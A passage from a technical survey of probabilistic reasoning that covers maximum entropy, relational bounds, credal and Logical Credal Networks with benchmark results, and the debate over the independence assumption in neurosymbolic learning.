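The problem is easier when few sentences are directly linked. As in Bayesian networks, the difficulty depends on treewidth, here that of a graph joining variables that appear in the same statement. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) proves that the time to check linear statements about probabilities is exponential only in the treewidth. The proof divides the variables into small overlapping groups and gives each group a table of unknowns. Extra equations ensure that neighbouring tables give the same probabilities for the variables they share. A chain of 30 sentences needs 29 groups of two, or 116 unknowns instead of more than a billion.

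This works because tables that agree on their overlaps can always be combined into one joint distribution. For example, we can combine a table for a and b with a table for b and c by making a and c independent given b. The construction shows only that a suitable distribution exists, so a and c need not actually be independent given b. Assuming this independence would not change the bounds on c, but it could change the bounds on "a and c", because no table contains both.

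*Probabilistic Satisfiability and Decomposition* makes a similar observation when comparing the linear programme with a partly specified belief network. The two give the same bounds, so the linear programme already takes some independences into account. Other independences would narrow the intervals, but they are hard to add. Ochoa Luna, de Campos and Cozman explain in *Independence in Relational Languages with Finite Domains* that these independences introduce products of unknowns, which make the programme nonlinear. The section on credal networks shows how a graph can organise independence assumptions.

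### Maximum entropy

An interval may be too wide to act on. One way to get a single answer is to choose, from all the distributions that fit the statements, the one with the greatest entropy:

H = −(sum over worlds of P(w) × log P(w)).

Entropy is greatest when the probabilities are equal, so the maximum-entropy rule spreads probability as evenly as the statements allow. Nilsson describes the result as the distribution that adds the least information to the statements.

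For P(rain) = 0.4 and P(wet) = 0.5, calculus shows that each world's probability must be a product of a constant, a factor included if it rains and a factor included if the ground is wet. It follows that n × b = r × w. Substituting the expressions from the beginning of the section gives

(0.1 + b) × b = (0.4 − b) × (0.5 − b),

and therefore b = 0.2, the same value as under independence. The four worlds have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, with an entropy of 1.37 using natural logarithms. The ten observations have an entropy of 1.28, because rain and wet ground are related in them.

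The value 0.2 is the midpoint of [0, 0.4] only by coincidence. If wet ground had probability 0.8, the interval would be [0.2, 0.4], with midpoint 0.3, but maximum entropy would give 0.32. In the example with P(a) = 0.7 and P(if a then b) = 0.9, maximum entropy does give the midpoint, 0.75, because it divides the undetermined 0.3 equally.

The main argument for maximum entropy is that it introduces no relation between sentences unless a statement requires one. It also gives a definite answer to every query, which helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A Markov logic network whose weights match the given probabilities uses the same rule. The drawback of maximum entropy is that later information can overturn the answer. If we learn that P(wet | rain) = 0.75, maximum entropy moves P(rain and wet) from 0.2 to 0.3, whereas the interval shrinks to a point it already contained.

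A more serious objection is that maximum entropy gives the same answer whether independence has been measured or nothing is known about it. In the earlier example of two neighbours who both report rain, it treats the reports as independent given the weather. It therefore gives rain a probability of 0.94, although the correct value is 0.80 if the second neighbour repeated the first.

Suppose, as before, that rain and no rain are equally likely, and that each of two neighbours reports rain with probability 0.8 if it is raining and 0.2 if it is not. Without any assumption about how the reports are related, the probability that both neighbours report rain is between 0.6 and 0.8 when it rains, and between 0 and 0.2 when it does not. The probability of rain given both reports therefore lies between 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 and 1. This interval includes 0.94, the probability if the reports are independent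 given the weather, but it also extends below 0.80, the probability given a single report, so two agreeing reports could be weaker evidence of rain than one.

The maximum entropy answer can also depend on the choice of vocabulary. Papai and colleagues give an example, adapted here to rain. If the only sentence is "it is raining" and we have no other information, maximum entropy gives rain probability 1/2. Suppose we add the sentence "Alice knows that it is raining". Nobody can know something false, so there are three possible worlds: rain that Alice knows about, rain that she doesn't know about, and no rain. Each gets probability 1/3, so rain has probability 2/3, although we have learned nothing about the weather. (Their article prints the figure as 1/3, which is the probability of no rain.) The interval for rain is [0, 1] with either vocabulary. Papai and colleagues avoid the problem by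 defining worlds more carefully, in terms of everything the person considers possible.

Assuming independence is a sensible default if whoever supplied the probabilities would have mentioned any strong relation between the sentences. It is much riskier when the probabilities come from separate experts who never considered how their subjects are related.

### Polynomial-time bounds for relational knowledge

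Another approach accepts bounds that may be too wide but are always valid. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* counts true as 1 and false as 0, and replaces the probabilities of worlds with the averages of products of these values. For example, the average of rain × wet is P(rain and wet). The method uses only products of at most d factors, where the user chooses d.

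Not every list of numbers can be the averages from a probability distribution. The method therefore requires the average of the square of any polynomial to be nonnegative whenever the square has degree at most d. The averages from any distribution meet this condition, but so do some lists that come from no distribution. The bounds are therefore valid for every distribution, but they may not be as narrow as possible.

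In the rain example, the interval depends on d. With d = 2, the condition is equivalent to requiring that the correlation between rain and wet ground lie between −1 and 1. P(rain and wet) can then differ from 0.2 by at most the square root of 0.24 × 0.25, which gives an interval from −0.04 to 0.44. With d = 4, the condition also allows the square of rain × wet, whose average is P(rain and wet), so this probability cannot be negative. Similarly, the square of rain × (1 − wet) shows that the probability cannot exceed 0.4, and the interval becomes exactly [0, 0.4].

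For rules about many objects, the method treats objects the rules do not name as interchangeable. It needs only as many of these unnamed objects as there are variables in the longest rule, even if the universe is infinite. In one example, any x and y in a love triangle with z are at war with probability at least 0.75. If everyone else is certainly in a love triangle with Antony and Cleopatra, the method proves that each of these other people is at war with Antony with probability at least 0.75. This rule has three variables, while fast methods for weighted model counting cover only certain two-variable formulas.

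For a fixed d and a fixed number of variables per rule, the running time is polynomial in the number of named objects, the number of rules and their length. The method detects incoherent statements if a degree-d proof of their incoherence exists. However, some problems with n yes-or-no sentences need a d proportional to n, and the computation then takes exponential time. The method also requires all quantities to have known limits, and it cannot express independence. Its bounds hold for every distribution that fits the statements, not only the one with maximum entropy, so it can refute a hypothesis. For example, the two original statements rule out P(rain and wet) = 0.45.

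### Bounds from incomplete data

The probabilities can be estimated from records, but real records often have gaps. Suppose that the state of the ground was recorded in only two of the four rainy observations, and that it was wet in both. Rain and wet ground then occurred together in at least two and at most four of the ten observations, so their frequency lies in [0.2, 0.4]. In *Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning*, Ge, Juba and colleagues (2026) compute such ranges for all the products in the programme, widen them to allow for sampling error, and add them to the user's statements. This method does not require guessing the missing values or fitting a complete model.

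At 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error in a single frequency is ±0.43 with ten observations, which makes the range useless, and ±0.04 with a thousand. Bounding many products at once requires a larger allowance.

Ge and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, their algorithm will probably accept a true set of statements and will probably detect a contradiction if a proof of degree d exists that uses only the given statements and facts that the data can confirm. The computation is polynomial in the input size when d and the number of variables per rule are fixed. But the number of examples stated in their theorems grows exponentially with the number of ground atomic sentences, which would make the method impractical. Their proof seems to need far fewer, since the sampling argument depends only on the logarithm of the number of products. They report no experiments.

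*Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (Ge and Juba, 2026) presents another method, which uses data to fill gaps in a proof. In the paper's example, the user knows that all squirrels live in trees and asks whether all squirrels are grey. If the data contain no tree-dweller of another colour, the algorithm adopts "all tree-dwellers are grey" as a premise and completes the proof. It returns the proof with a lower bound on the probability that the learned premises hold without exception.

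The probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that the separate premises are false, as in the Fréchet bounds. If one premise holds without exception in 99% of worlds and the other in 95%, the conclusion holds in at least 94%.

Incomplete data can support a general rule only if they would sometimes reveal its exceptions. Ge and Juba therefore assume that whenever a rule is false, an observation shows a counterexample with at least some fixed probability. They prove that without such an assumption the data may look the same whether the rule is true or false. If every observation is complete, 60 observations without a counterexample are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a given rule holds in at least 95% of worlds. If only a tenth of the exceptions are visible, the number rises to 600.

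Finding the missing premises takes many more examples, because the algorithm chooses among many possible rules. If checking the proof takes little memory, the number of examples and the running time are quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The algorithm is guaranteed to find a proof only when suitable missing premises hold without exception, so it can fail if a single rule, such as one that assigns grey fur to a species, has a rare mutant as an exception.

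## Credal networks and logics with partial independence

Bounds computed without any independence assumption are often too wide to use, while a Bayesian network needs an exact number in every row of every table. A credal network keeps a Bayesian network's directed graph and independences but allows a row to hold an interval or, more generally, a credal set (a set of probability distributions).

### Intervals in place of numbers

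Suppose an arrow runs from rain to wet ground, and we know only that P(rain) is in [0.3, 0.5], P(wet | rain) is in [0.7, 0.8] and P(wet | no rain) is in [0.2, 0.4]. The ten observations fit these intervals. Picking one number from each interval gives an ordinary Bayesian network, in which

P(wet) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) + P(no rain) × P(wet | no rain).

The smallest possible value is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35 and the largest is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, so the answer is [0.35, 0.60]. If we see wet ground, the probability of rain is at least 0.21/(0.21 + 0.28) = 0.43 and at most 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. The lower bound for wet ground used 0.2 for P(wet | no rain), but the lower bound for rain uses 0.4, so each query needs its own search. *CREPO* (2021), a collection of test problems for credal networks, gives the general formula for a lower probability:

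lower P(query) = minimum, over all permitted tables, of the sum over worlds where the query is true of the product of P(Xi | parents of Xi).

The upper probability is the corresponding maximum. P(query) changes linearly with each number when the others are fixed, so only the ends of the intervals need to be checked. This example has three intervals, which give eight combinations. The five-variable weather network has 11 numbers, which would give 2,048.

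*Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments* (Cozman, de Campos and colleagues, 2012, first presented in 2004) lists several sources of such intervals, including disagreement between experts and confidence intervals from data. Intervals can also replace an assumption that is hard to justify. Suppose rain alone wets the grass with probability 0.7 and the sprinkler alone with probability 0.8. The usual rule for separate causes gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94 when both occur. If we assume only that an extra cause never makes the effect less likely, the probability is in [0.8, 1].

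A missing arrow can narrow a probability interval considerably. The numbers in this example come from an early version of *Logical Credal Networks* (Qian, Marinescu and colleagues, 2021), but the story is added here. Rain has a probability in [0.3, 0.7]. The sprinkler runs with a probability in [0.1, 0.2] if it rains and [0.6, 0.7] if it does not. The water bill is low with a probability in [0.3, 0.4] if the sprinkler ran and [0.8, 0.9] if it did not. No arrow joins rain to the bill, so the bill is independent of rain once we know whether the sprinkler ran. The probability of a low bill given rain is therefore in [0.70, 0.85]. Without this independence, the same intervals give the wider range [0.45, 1], because rainy days could have unusually high or low bills.

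### Two meanings of independence

Independence has more than one meaning when probabilities are intervals. In the published version of *Logical Credal Networks*, Marinescu, Qian and colleagues (2022) use an example to show what independence adds. Alice and Bob are each late for work with a probability in [0.3, 0.7], and the goal is to find the probability that exactly one is late.

| Assumption | Probability that exactly one is late |
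|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| Epistemic irrelevance | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Strong independence | 0.42 to 0.58 |

With no assumption, they might always travel together, or one might be late exactly when the other is not.

Under strong independence, every extreme distribution in the credal set (one that is not a mixture of others in the set) is a product of one distribution for Alice and one for Bob. If both are late with probability 0.3, the probability that exactly one is late is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If one is late with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, it is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Mixtures of these distributions need not be products, but they cannot change the bounds, since an average lies between the values being averaged.

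Epistemic irrelevance is a weaker condition. Alice's lateness is irrelevant to Bob's if learning whether Alice is late does not change the lower and upper probabilities that Bob is late. Suppose both are late with probability 0.35, neither is late with probability 0.35, and each is late alone with probability 0.15. Learning that Alice is late raises the probability that Bob is late from 0.5 to 0.7. Irrelevance allows this distribution because 0.7 is within Bob's interval. The probability that exactly one of them is late is then only 0.30.

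Irrelevance also need not be mutual. If we assume only that Alice's lateness is irrelevant to Bob's, her probability of being late can be 0.7, and his can be 0.7 when she is late and 0.3 when she is not. Learning that Bob is late then raises Alice's probability to 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84, which is above her original upper bound.

Strong independence suits a case where one true Bayesian network exists but we do not know its exact probabilities, while irrelevance suits cautious beliefs about how two things are related when we are unwilling to call them independent in any exact sense.

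The choice also affects computation. Irrelevance gives linear conditions on the probabilities of worlds, such as P(both late) ≤ 0.7 × P(Alice late). Strong independence requires P(both late) = P(Alice late) × P(Bob late), which is nonlinear because it multiplies unknowns. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) shows that many queries that are NP-hard under strong independence are feasible under irrelevance. At the time, however, most available algorithms for irrelevance worked only on trees and for a limited range of queries.

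### How much harder inference becomes

The results below are for strong independence, with each row's interval specified separately. A polytree is a directed graph with at most one path between any two variables when the directions of the arrows are ignored.

| Graph | Bayesian network | Credal network |
|---|---|---|
| Polytree, yes-or-no variables | polynomial | polynomial |
| Polytree, variables with more values | polynomial | NP-complete |
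| Any graph | as hard as counting solutions | NP^PP-complete |

NP^PP is the class of problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a solver for counting problems. In a credal network, the guess is a choice of interval endpoints, and checking it means solving an ordinary Bayesian network. The search over endpoints would still be difficult even if Bayesian networks could be solved instantly. Cozman and colleagues proved the NP^PP result and note that finding the most probable values of some variables in a Bayesian network, while summing over the others, is equally hard.

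*CREPO* points out that low treewidth no longer guarantees efficient inference, because an algorithm may have to track many combinations of endpoints even when each table is small. This problem does not arise for yes-or-no variables on a polytree. A set of distributions for such a variable reduces to a lower and an upper probability, so the 2U algorithm, published in 1998, passes just two numbers along each arrow. When a variable has three or more values, the set can have many corners, and their number can multiply from one variable to the next.

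Networks that mix exact probabilities with intervals can also be manageable. Inference with binary variables is about as hard as in a Bayesian network with the same graph if the intervals occur only outside the parts of the graph that contain loops and the parts are joined in a polytree.

For other networks, Cozman and colleagues write the query as an optimisation problem and use variable elimination to keep it small. In a chain of five variables with three values each, the direct formula has 81 products. Adding unknowns for the intermediate probabilities reduces this to 30 products of two factors each. Their solver replaces each product with a new unknown to get a linear programme, then splits the ranges of the original unknowns until the replacements are accurate enough. On networks of 37 yes-or-no variables, its average error was about 1.1%, compared with 5.6% for an earlier approximate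 method. Exact methods had previously handled about 15 variables on polytrees and about eight three-valued variables on graphs with loops.

Logical structure can also help make inference tractable. *Tractable inference in credal sentential decision diagrams* attaches credal sets to a logical circuit similar to the rewritten formulas used for probabilistic logic programs. One of its algorithms is always exact, but two others may return bounds that are too wide when parts of the circuit are connected in several ways.

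### Putting formulas into the network

Cozman and colleagues also combine credal sets with rules about objects. For example, a rule may state that if y shot x and y's gun was loaded, then x is killed with a probability between p and q. Grounding the rules produces a credal network over atomic sentences, just as grounding a relational model produces a Bayesian network.

In 2008 Cozman, de Campos and José Carlos Ferreira da Rocha developed this into a probabilistic logic with independence. The user must supply an acyclic graph over the atomic sentences and a list of bounds on the probabilities of formulas. The graph specifies which sentences are independent, and the bounds restrict the distributions as in Nilsson's logic. A distribution must satisfy both. The formulas can be more varied than the rows of a table.

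Logical Credal Networks instead derive the independences from the statements themselves. Each statement has the form

l ≤ P(q) ≤ u or l ≤ P(q | r) ≤ u,

where q and r can be any formulas. The statements may form cycles, and several may concern the same sentence. An ordinary credal network forbids this. If wet ground has a table that depends on rain, for instance, nobody can add a separate estimate of P(wet), even if another expert has one.

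The independences come from a graph with a node for each atomic sentence and for each formula. A statement about P(q | r) adds arrows from the atomic sentences in r to r, from r to q, and from q to the atomic sentences in q. By default, it also adds arrows from those atomic sentences back to q, so that they all depend on one another, but the user can turn these arrows off.

A parent of an atomic sentence x is any atomic sentence with a path to x that passes only through formulas. A descendant is any atomic sentence that can be reached from x without passing through a parent of x. The Markov condition is then:

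x is independent of every atomic sentence that is neither its parent nor its descendant, given its parents.

For statements that describe a Bayesian network, this gives the usual independences. If all the statements are about unconditional probabilities and keep their return arrows, it gives the independences of a Markov logic network with the same formulas. Suppose one statement bounds the probability that Charles and Dan either both call the police or both don't, given that an alarm sounds. Charles's parents are then the alarm and Dan, so once we know whether the alarm sounded and whether Dan called, learning whether there was a burglary does not change the probability that Charles calls.

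### What the Markov condition leaves open

Adding a statement can widen an interval in this logic, which never happens in Nilsson's. For example, Alice's and Bob's lateness are independent by default, which gives the interval [0.42, 0.58]. Adding the statement that "Alice or Bob is late" has a probability between 0 and 1 gives no numerical information, but its arrows make the two sentences each other's parents, so they are no longer independent and the interval widens to [0, 1]. Leaving out such a statement therefore amounts to assuming independence, and a user who knows that two things are related but not how strongly must say so.

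Assuming independence can also make coherent statements incoherent. In an example from *Approximate Inference in Logical Credal Networks* (Marinescu, Qian and colleagues, 2023), a burglary has probability at least 0.1, an earthquake at least 0.05, and an alarm at least 0.8 if either occurs but at most 0.08 overall. All four statements could just hold if earthquakes happened only during burglaries, since 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. But the Markov condition makes burglaries and earthquakes independent, so at least one occurs with probability at least 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. The alarm then has probability at least 0.8 × 0.145 = 0.116, so no distribution fits. (Marinescu and colleagues probably meant the 0.08 bound for alarms with neither cause, since they describe it as accidental triggering.) A credal network with separately specified rows cannot become incoherent in this way, because any choice of numbers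 gives a valid Bayesian network.

Worlds with probability zero weaken the Markov condition. *Markov Conditions and Factorization in Logical Credal Networks* (Cozman, 2023) proves that if the graph has no directed cycles and every world has positive probability, the condition implies a factorisation into smaller functions. The factorisation can fail when some worlds have probability zero. Suppose one statement bounds the probability of "rain or wet", another bounds the probability of "Alice smokes or Alice coughs", and the four atomic sentences are all true together with probability 0.5 and all false together with probability 0.5. Once we know whether the ground is wet, rain is certain or impossible, so learning about Alice adds nothing. The same reasoning applies to the other three sentences. The distribution therefore satisfies the Markov condition, although rain and Alice's smoking always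 occur together and no statement connects them.

Cozman suggests requiring every world to have at least some small probability, such as 0.001. If a rule must hold without exception, one can instead delete the worlds that violate it and require the rest to have positive probability.

In a long cycle, where each sentence influences the next and the last influences the first, every sentence is a descendant of every other. The Markov condition then implies no independence, so the bounds are as wide as in Nilsson's logic. Cozman proposes a stronger condition that makes each sentence in the cycle independent of the others given its two neighbours. *Dealing with cycles in graph-based probabilistic models* (Cozman, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory of graphs with both directed and undirected edges to obtain a factorisation for networks with cycles.

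### Experiments

Exact inference in a Logical Credal Network still needs one unknown for each world. In tests on random networks by Marinescu and colleagues, queries took 0.04 seconds on average with five atomic sentences, about six and a half minutes with ten, and almost five hours with eleven. Queries with twelve exceeded the 24-hour limit.

They then tested accuracy on a version of Mastermind, a game in which a player tries to find a hidden code of four coloured pegs from feedback on earlier guesses. In this version, the feedback is sometimes false. The methods were given bounds of 0.3 and 0.7 on the probability of false feedback in each round, and tighter bounds on combinations, such as false feedback in both round 1 and round 2. The test used ten sets of about 730 puzzles.

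Another test was to find the 2,654 frauds among 100,000 credit card transactions, using statistics from past transactions and three rules, such as "an account with an earlier fraud will have another". The F1 score combines the share of flagged transactions that are frauds with the share of frauds that are flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Mastermind accuracy | Mastermind time (seconds) | Fraud F1 score |
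|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | not tested | not tested | 0.41 |
| Bayesian network | 65.7% | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Credal network, highest lower bound | 64.4% | 17 | 0.09 |
| ProbLog | 65.7% | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Markov logic network | 65.3% | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Logical Credal Network, highest lower bound | 71.1% | 1,029 | 0.63 |
| Logical Credal Network, maximum entropy | 72.5% | 85 | not tested |

Mastermind is the clearest case where assuming independence makes an unusable answer usable. Nilsson's logic scored 0% when it had to choose the code with the highest lower bound on its probability. Without independence, each pattern of lies has probability 0 under some distribution, so every code had a lower bound of 0.

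The margins over the other methods are harder to interpret. The Bayesian network, credal network and ProbLog had less information because they did not use the bounds on combinations of lies. The Markov logic network did use them, but its weights came from converting the midpoint of each interval separately, which is unreliable (see the section on Markov logic). The puzzles also suited the new method because the program that generated them drew the lies independently. The most accurate version replaced the set of distributions with the one with maximum entropy, so the gain came from combining the statements, not from keeping intervals.

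In the fraud test, the Bayesian and credal networks did badly because adding the rules as parents of "fraud" left no way to include the overall fraud rate. The lead over ProbLog, 0.63 to 0.60, is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.05 across the ten test runs. The intervals for the rules came from the test data in place of expert knowledge, so the scores may be higher than they would be on new transactions.

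### Faster algorithms

Older message-passing methods do not work when several statements concern the same sentence. In an example from Qian and colleagues, P(a) is in [0.2, 0.3], P(b | a) is in [0.6, 0.7] and P(b | not a) is in [0.1, 0.2], so P(b) must be in [0.2, 0.35]. If another source puts P(b) in [0.3, 0.4], the correct answer is the overlap, [0.3, 0.35]. The 2U algorithm returns [0.1, 0.26] because it multiplies the odds from the two sources as if they were separate pieces of evidence.

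ARIEL, the algorithm in *Approximate Inference in Logical Credal Networks*, takes the overlap of the bounds instead. It groups statements that mention the same atomic sentences. For each group, it computes new bounds on one of the group's sentences from the group's statements and the current bounds on the other sentences, which it treats as independent. It then keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found for each atomic sentence, and repeats the process until the bounds converge.

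On random polytrees with up to ten atomic sentences, ARIEL's bounds matched the exact ones almost perfectly. On other graphs the average error was between 0.03 and 0.11, which is large for someone relying on guaranteed bounds. Marinescu and colleagues state a theorem that the algorithm is exact on every graph without directed cycles, but their results for acyclic graphs that are not polytrees contradict it. On acyclic graphs with ten sentences, ARIEL took about four seconds and the exact method took almost five hours. ARIEL also handled 100,000 sentences in about 25 hours, although no exact answers exist at that size for comparison.

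Later work looks for the most probable explanation of some evidence, meaning the most probable assignment of true or false to the unobserved sentences. Each assignment has a probability interval, so the user must choose whether to maximise the lower or upper bound. Marinescu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Logical Credal Networks*, found that exact search could handle only about eight atomic sentences within two hours. An approximate method based on ARIEL handled 70 in about two minutes or less. However, it chooses each truth value separately, and slower searches that started from its answer usually found a better one. They also propose using these networks to check a language model's output against sources that may disagree, though they tested only the speed, on randomly generated examples.

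Similar work exists for ordinary credal networks. *Credal Marginal MAP* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya et al., 2023) studies explanations that cover only some of the variables. *Branch and Bound Search for Exact MAP Inference in Credal Networks* (Marinescu, Cozman et al., 2026) presents a method for finding exact explanations that cover all the unobserved variables. The method splits the problem into independent parts and skips assignments that cannot beat the best one found so far. It applies to large credal networks but does not accept arbitrary formulas or cycles.

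## Independence between concepts recognised by neural networks

In the systems described so far, someone supplies the probabilities or estimates them from data tables, whereas a neurosymbolic predictor gets them from a neural network. The network takes an input such as a photograph and outputs probabilities for concepts, which are atomic sentences such as "the red light is on". A logical program then turns the concepts into a label, such as "stop". Most of these predictors assume that the concepts are independent given the input. Since 2024, researchers have disputed how much harm this assumption does.

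### Learning concepts from labels

The training data usually contain inputs and labels but no concepts. In a standard exercise, each input is a pair of handwritten digits from a collection called MNIST, and the label is their sum. If the label is 3, the digits could be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0, so the predictor adds the probabilities of these four worlds. For an input x, a world c and a label y,

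P(y | x) = sum of P(c | x) over all worlds c for which the program returns y.

This is weighted model counting with weights from the network. Training minimises the semantic loss, −log P(y | x), which is 0 when the predictor assigns probability 1 to the right label.

The independence assumption is

P(c | x) = P(c1 | x) × … × P(cn | x).

If the concepts are treated as independent, a network for n yes-or-no concepts needs n outputs instead of 2^n − 1, and existing model-counting methods apply directly. DeepProbLog normally makes this assumption. It extends ProbLog by using neural networks to supply the probabilities of the independent facts.

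Assuming that concepts are independent does no harm if the input and the training data determine the value of every concept, because a distribution that puts all its probability on one world is always a product of distributions over the individual concepts. The assumption can fail if the input leaves a concept uncertain, for example because glare hides a traffic light, or if the labels do not determine what each concept looks like.

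### Two lights that cannot both be on

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, illustrate the problem with the rule that a traffic light's red and green lamps are never both on. Suppose the network gives red probability p and green probability q. Under independence, both are on with probability pq, so

P(rule holds) = 1 − pq.

This equals 1 only if p or q is 0. A 50–50 split between "red only" and "green only" requires p = q = 0.5, but then all four worlds have probability 0.25, including the forbidden one, so the rule holds with probability 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. A joint distribution that gives "red only" and "green only" probability 0.5 each has a loss of 0. Training an independent network on this rule therefore pushes p or q towards 0, although the rule gives no reason to prefer either lamp.

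The general theorem uses implicants, which are lists of truth values for some of the concepts that guarantee the rule whatever the other concepts are. For example, "red is off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that an independent distribution satisfies a rule with certainty exactly when the concepts it gives probability 0 or 1 form an implicant. The more concepts each implicant has to fix, the more concepts the network must be certain about, whether or not it has evidence, and they attribute this overconfidence to the independence assumption.

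They also prove that the loss is usually not convex over independent distributions. It is convex there only if the rule fixes some concepts and leaves the others completely free. Over all joint distributions the loss is convex, so any mixture of two perfect solutions is also perfect. Perfect independent solutions, however, can be disconnected. For the rule "exactly one of a and b is true", known as exclusive or (XOR), the only such solutions are "a is certain and b impossible" and the reverse. Any gradual change from one to the other passes through a point where the rule holds with probability 0.5 or less. The solutions for digit sums are also isolated points, while those for the traffic light are connected through "both off". Because these results concern the output probabilities and not the network's internal parameters, they suggest but do not prove that training will be difficult.

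A possible remedy is to condition on the rule afterwards. With p = q = 0.5, this removes "both on" and gives each of the other three worlds probability 1/3. Van Krieken and colleagues answer that training moves away from p = q = 0.5 towards a point where one lamp is certainly off, and that conditioning on the rule changes nothing there.

### The missing negative examples

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) object that this analysis uses only part of the loss. Training sets normally also include examples that break the rule. For these, the loss is −log(pq), which is small only if the network gives both lamps a high probability.

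Faronius and Dos Martires tested the objection in DeepProbLog, using an MNIST image of a 1 for a lamp that is on and a 0 for one that is off. The 3,200 training pairs were labelled only by whether they obeyed the rule. Averaged over 20 runs, the trained networks gave the correct world a probability close to 1 for all four combinations, so they had learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly without any digit labels. When the researchers left out the rule-breaking examples, the bias returned, and the networks predicted "both off" for every pair, even for two 1s.

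They also trained a network with one output for each of the four worlds, which makes no independence assumption. For pairs that obeyed the rule, it favoured the same world whatever the images showed. Earlier work had named this the winner-take-all effect. When several outputs are equally acceptable, training favours whichever starts with the highest probability. The labels never distinguish the three permitted worlds, so they don't train the network to match those worlds to the right images. Independence helped in this task because a network with a separate output for each lamp can learn from the rule-breaking pairs what a lit lamp looks like and use this in the other pairs.

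The experiment does not refute the theorems. The loss for each example is still −log P(y | x), so the theorems apply to each example separately, with the rule for its label. Negative examples help because they provide information about other inputs.

### Swapped digits

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that the traffic-light task leaves a network with no uncertainty to represent. Only one world breaks the rule, so every negative example shows the network what two lit lamps look like.

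They use XOR instead. Each input is a pair of images of 0s and 1s, and the label indicates whether the digits differ. A network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the labels right. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong mapping from images to concepts that still produces the correct labels. The training data include both labels, so the objection about negative examples does not apply. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 learned the swapped digits with high confidence. More data of the same kind would not help, because both the correct and the swapped mappings fit it perfectly.

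Given images of a 1 and a 0, a predictor that is unsure which image shows which digit would assign probability 0.5 to "1 and 0" and 0.5 to "0 and 1". An independent model can give each digit a probability of 0.5, but it then also assigns 0.25 each to "0 and 0" and "1 and 1", and predicts the label no better than chance. It therefore cannot express this uncertainty and also predict the label reliably.

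Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this limit is general. An independent model can spread its probability over several readings only if, for every input, the worlds they produce are exactly those that some implicant allows. The program must therefore fix the values of some concepts and leave the rest free, which few useful programs do. One that does is a program whose label is simply the first concept, so the model can assign any probability to the second.

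*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a survey of reasoning shortcuts, explains why digit sums do not reveal the problem. If the same network reads both images, two images of the digit d must add up to 2d, which determines d. In XOR, two 0s have the same label as two 1s, so the label does not determine the digit. A predictor can therefore do well on digit addition, the field's best-known exercise, and still learn shortcuts on other tasks.

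Such a shortcut can be dangerous when another task reuses the concepts. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because it stops for both, it can confuse the two without making a wrong decision. The same concepts would fail in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

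### A fixed program or a whole language

Faronius and Dos Martires also argue that independent facts do not limit DeepProbLog, because its language can represent any distribution. As with ordinary probabilistic logic programs, extra facts can make conclusions depend on one another. For the traffic light, a fact "coin" with probability 0.5 and the rules "red if coin" and "green if not coin" make exactly one of red and green true, each with probability 0.5, which the independent facts p and q cannot do.

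Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but point out that it changes the program. Benchmarks supply a fixed program and list of facts, and researchers who test predictors on them do not normally add facts. The two claims are compatible because the theorems limit what a network can express through a given program, while the argument about expressive power concerns all the programs someone could write. To get around the limit, a user has to suspect a dependence and add facts for it.

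### Dropping independence is not enough

A model that can represent the correct uncertainty may still not learn it. Van Krieken and colleagues compared an independent model with two others, one with an output for each world and one that predicts the second digit after choosing the first. They trained each with the semantic loss and with an "even-spread" loss, which favours equal probabilities for all worlds that fit the label. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

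| Model | Loss | Traffic light: concept accuracy | Traffic light: calibration error | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | semantic | 99.9% | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| One output per world | semantic | 69.3% | 29.7 | 45.0 |
| One output per world | even-spread | 75.7% | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| One digit after the other | semantic | 99.9% | 0.1 | 55.0 |
| One digit after the other | even-spread | 88.8% | 15.0 | 10.2 |

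All five predicted the labels with at least 99.7% accuracy. The independent model with the even-spread loss, which is not in the table, failed to learn even the labels.

With the semantic loss, the model that reads one digit after the other was as overconfident on XOR as the independent model. The even-spread loss corrected most of this overconfidence but made the same model worse on the traffic light task, because it pushes the model towards uncertainty even where the data can determine the answer. No combination did well on both tasks, so a user would need some idea in advance of whether the task has a shortcut.

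### Mixtures and circuits

A mixture takes a weighted average of several independent distributions. For XOR, two are enough, one for each reading of the digits. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that mixtures of two already connect the perfect solutions of any rule. However, representing all the uncertainty that a rule permits can take exponentially many components. For the rule "an odd number of these ten concepts are true", every implicant fixes all ten concepts, so a mixture needs 512 components to do this.

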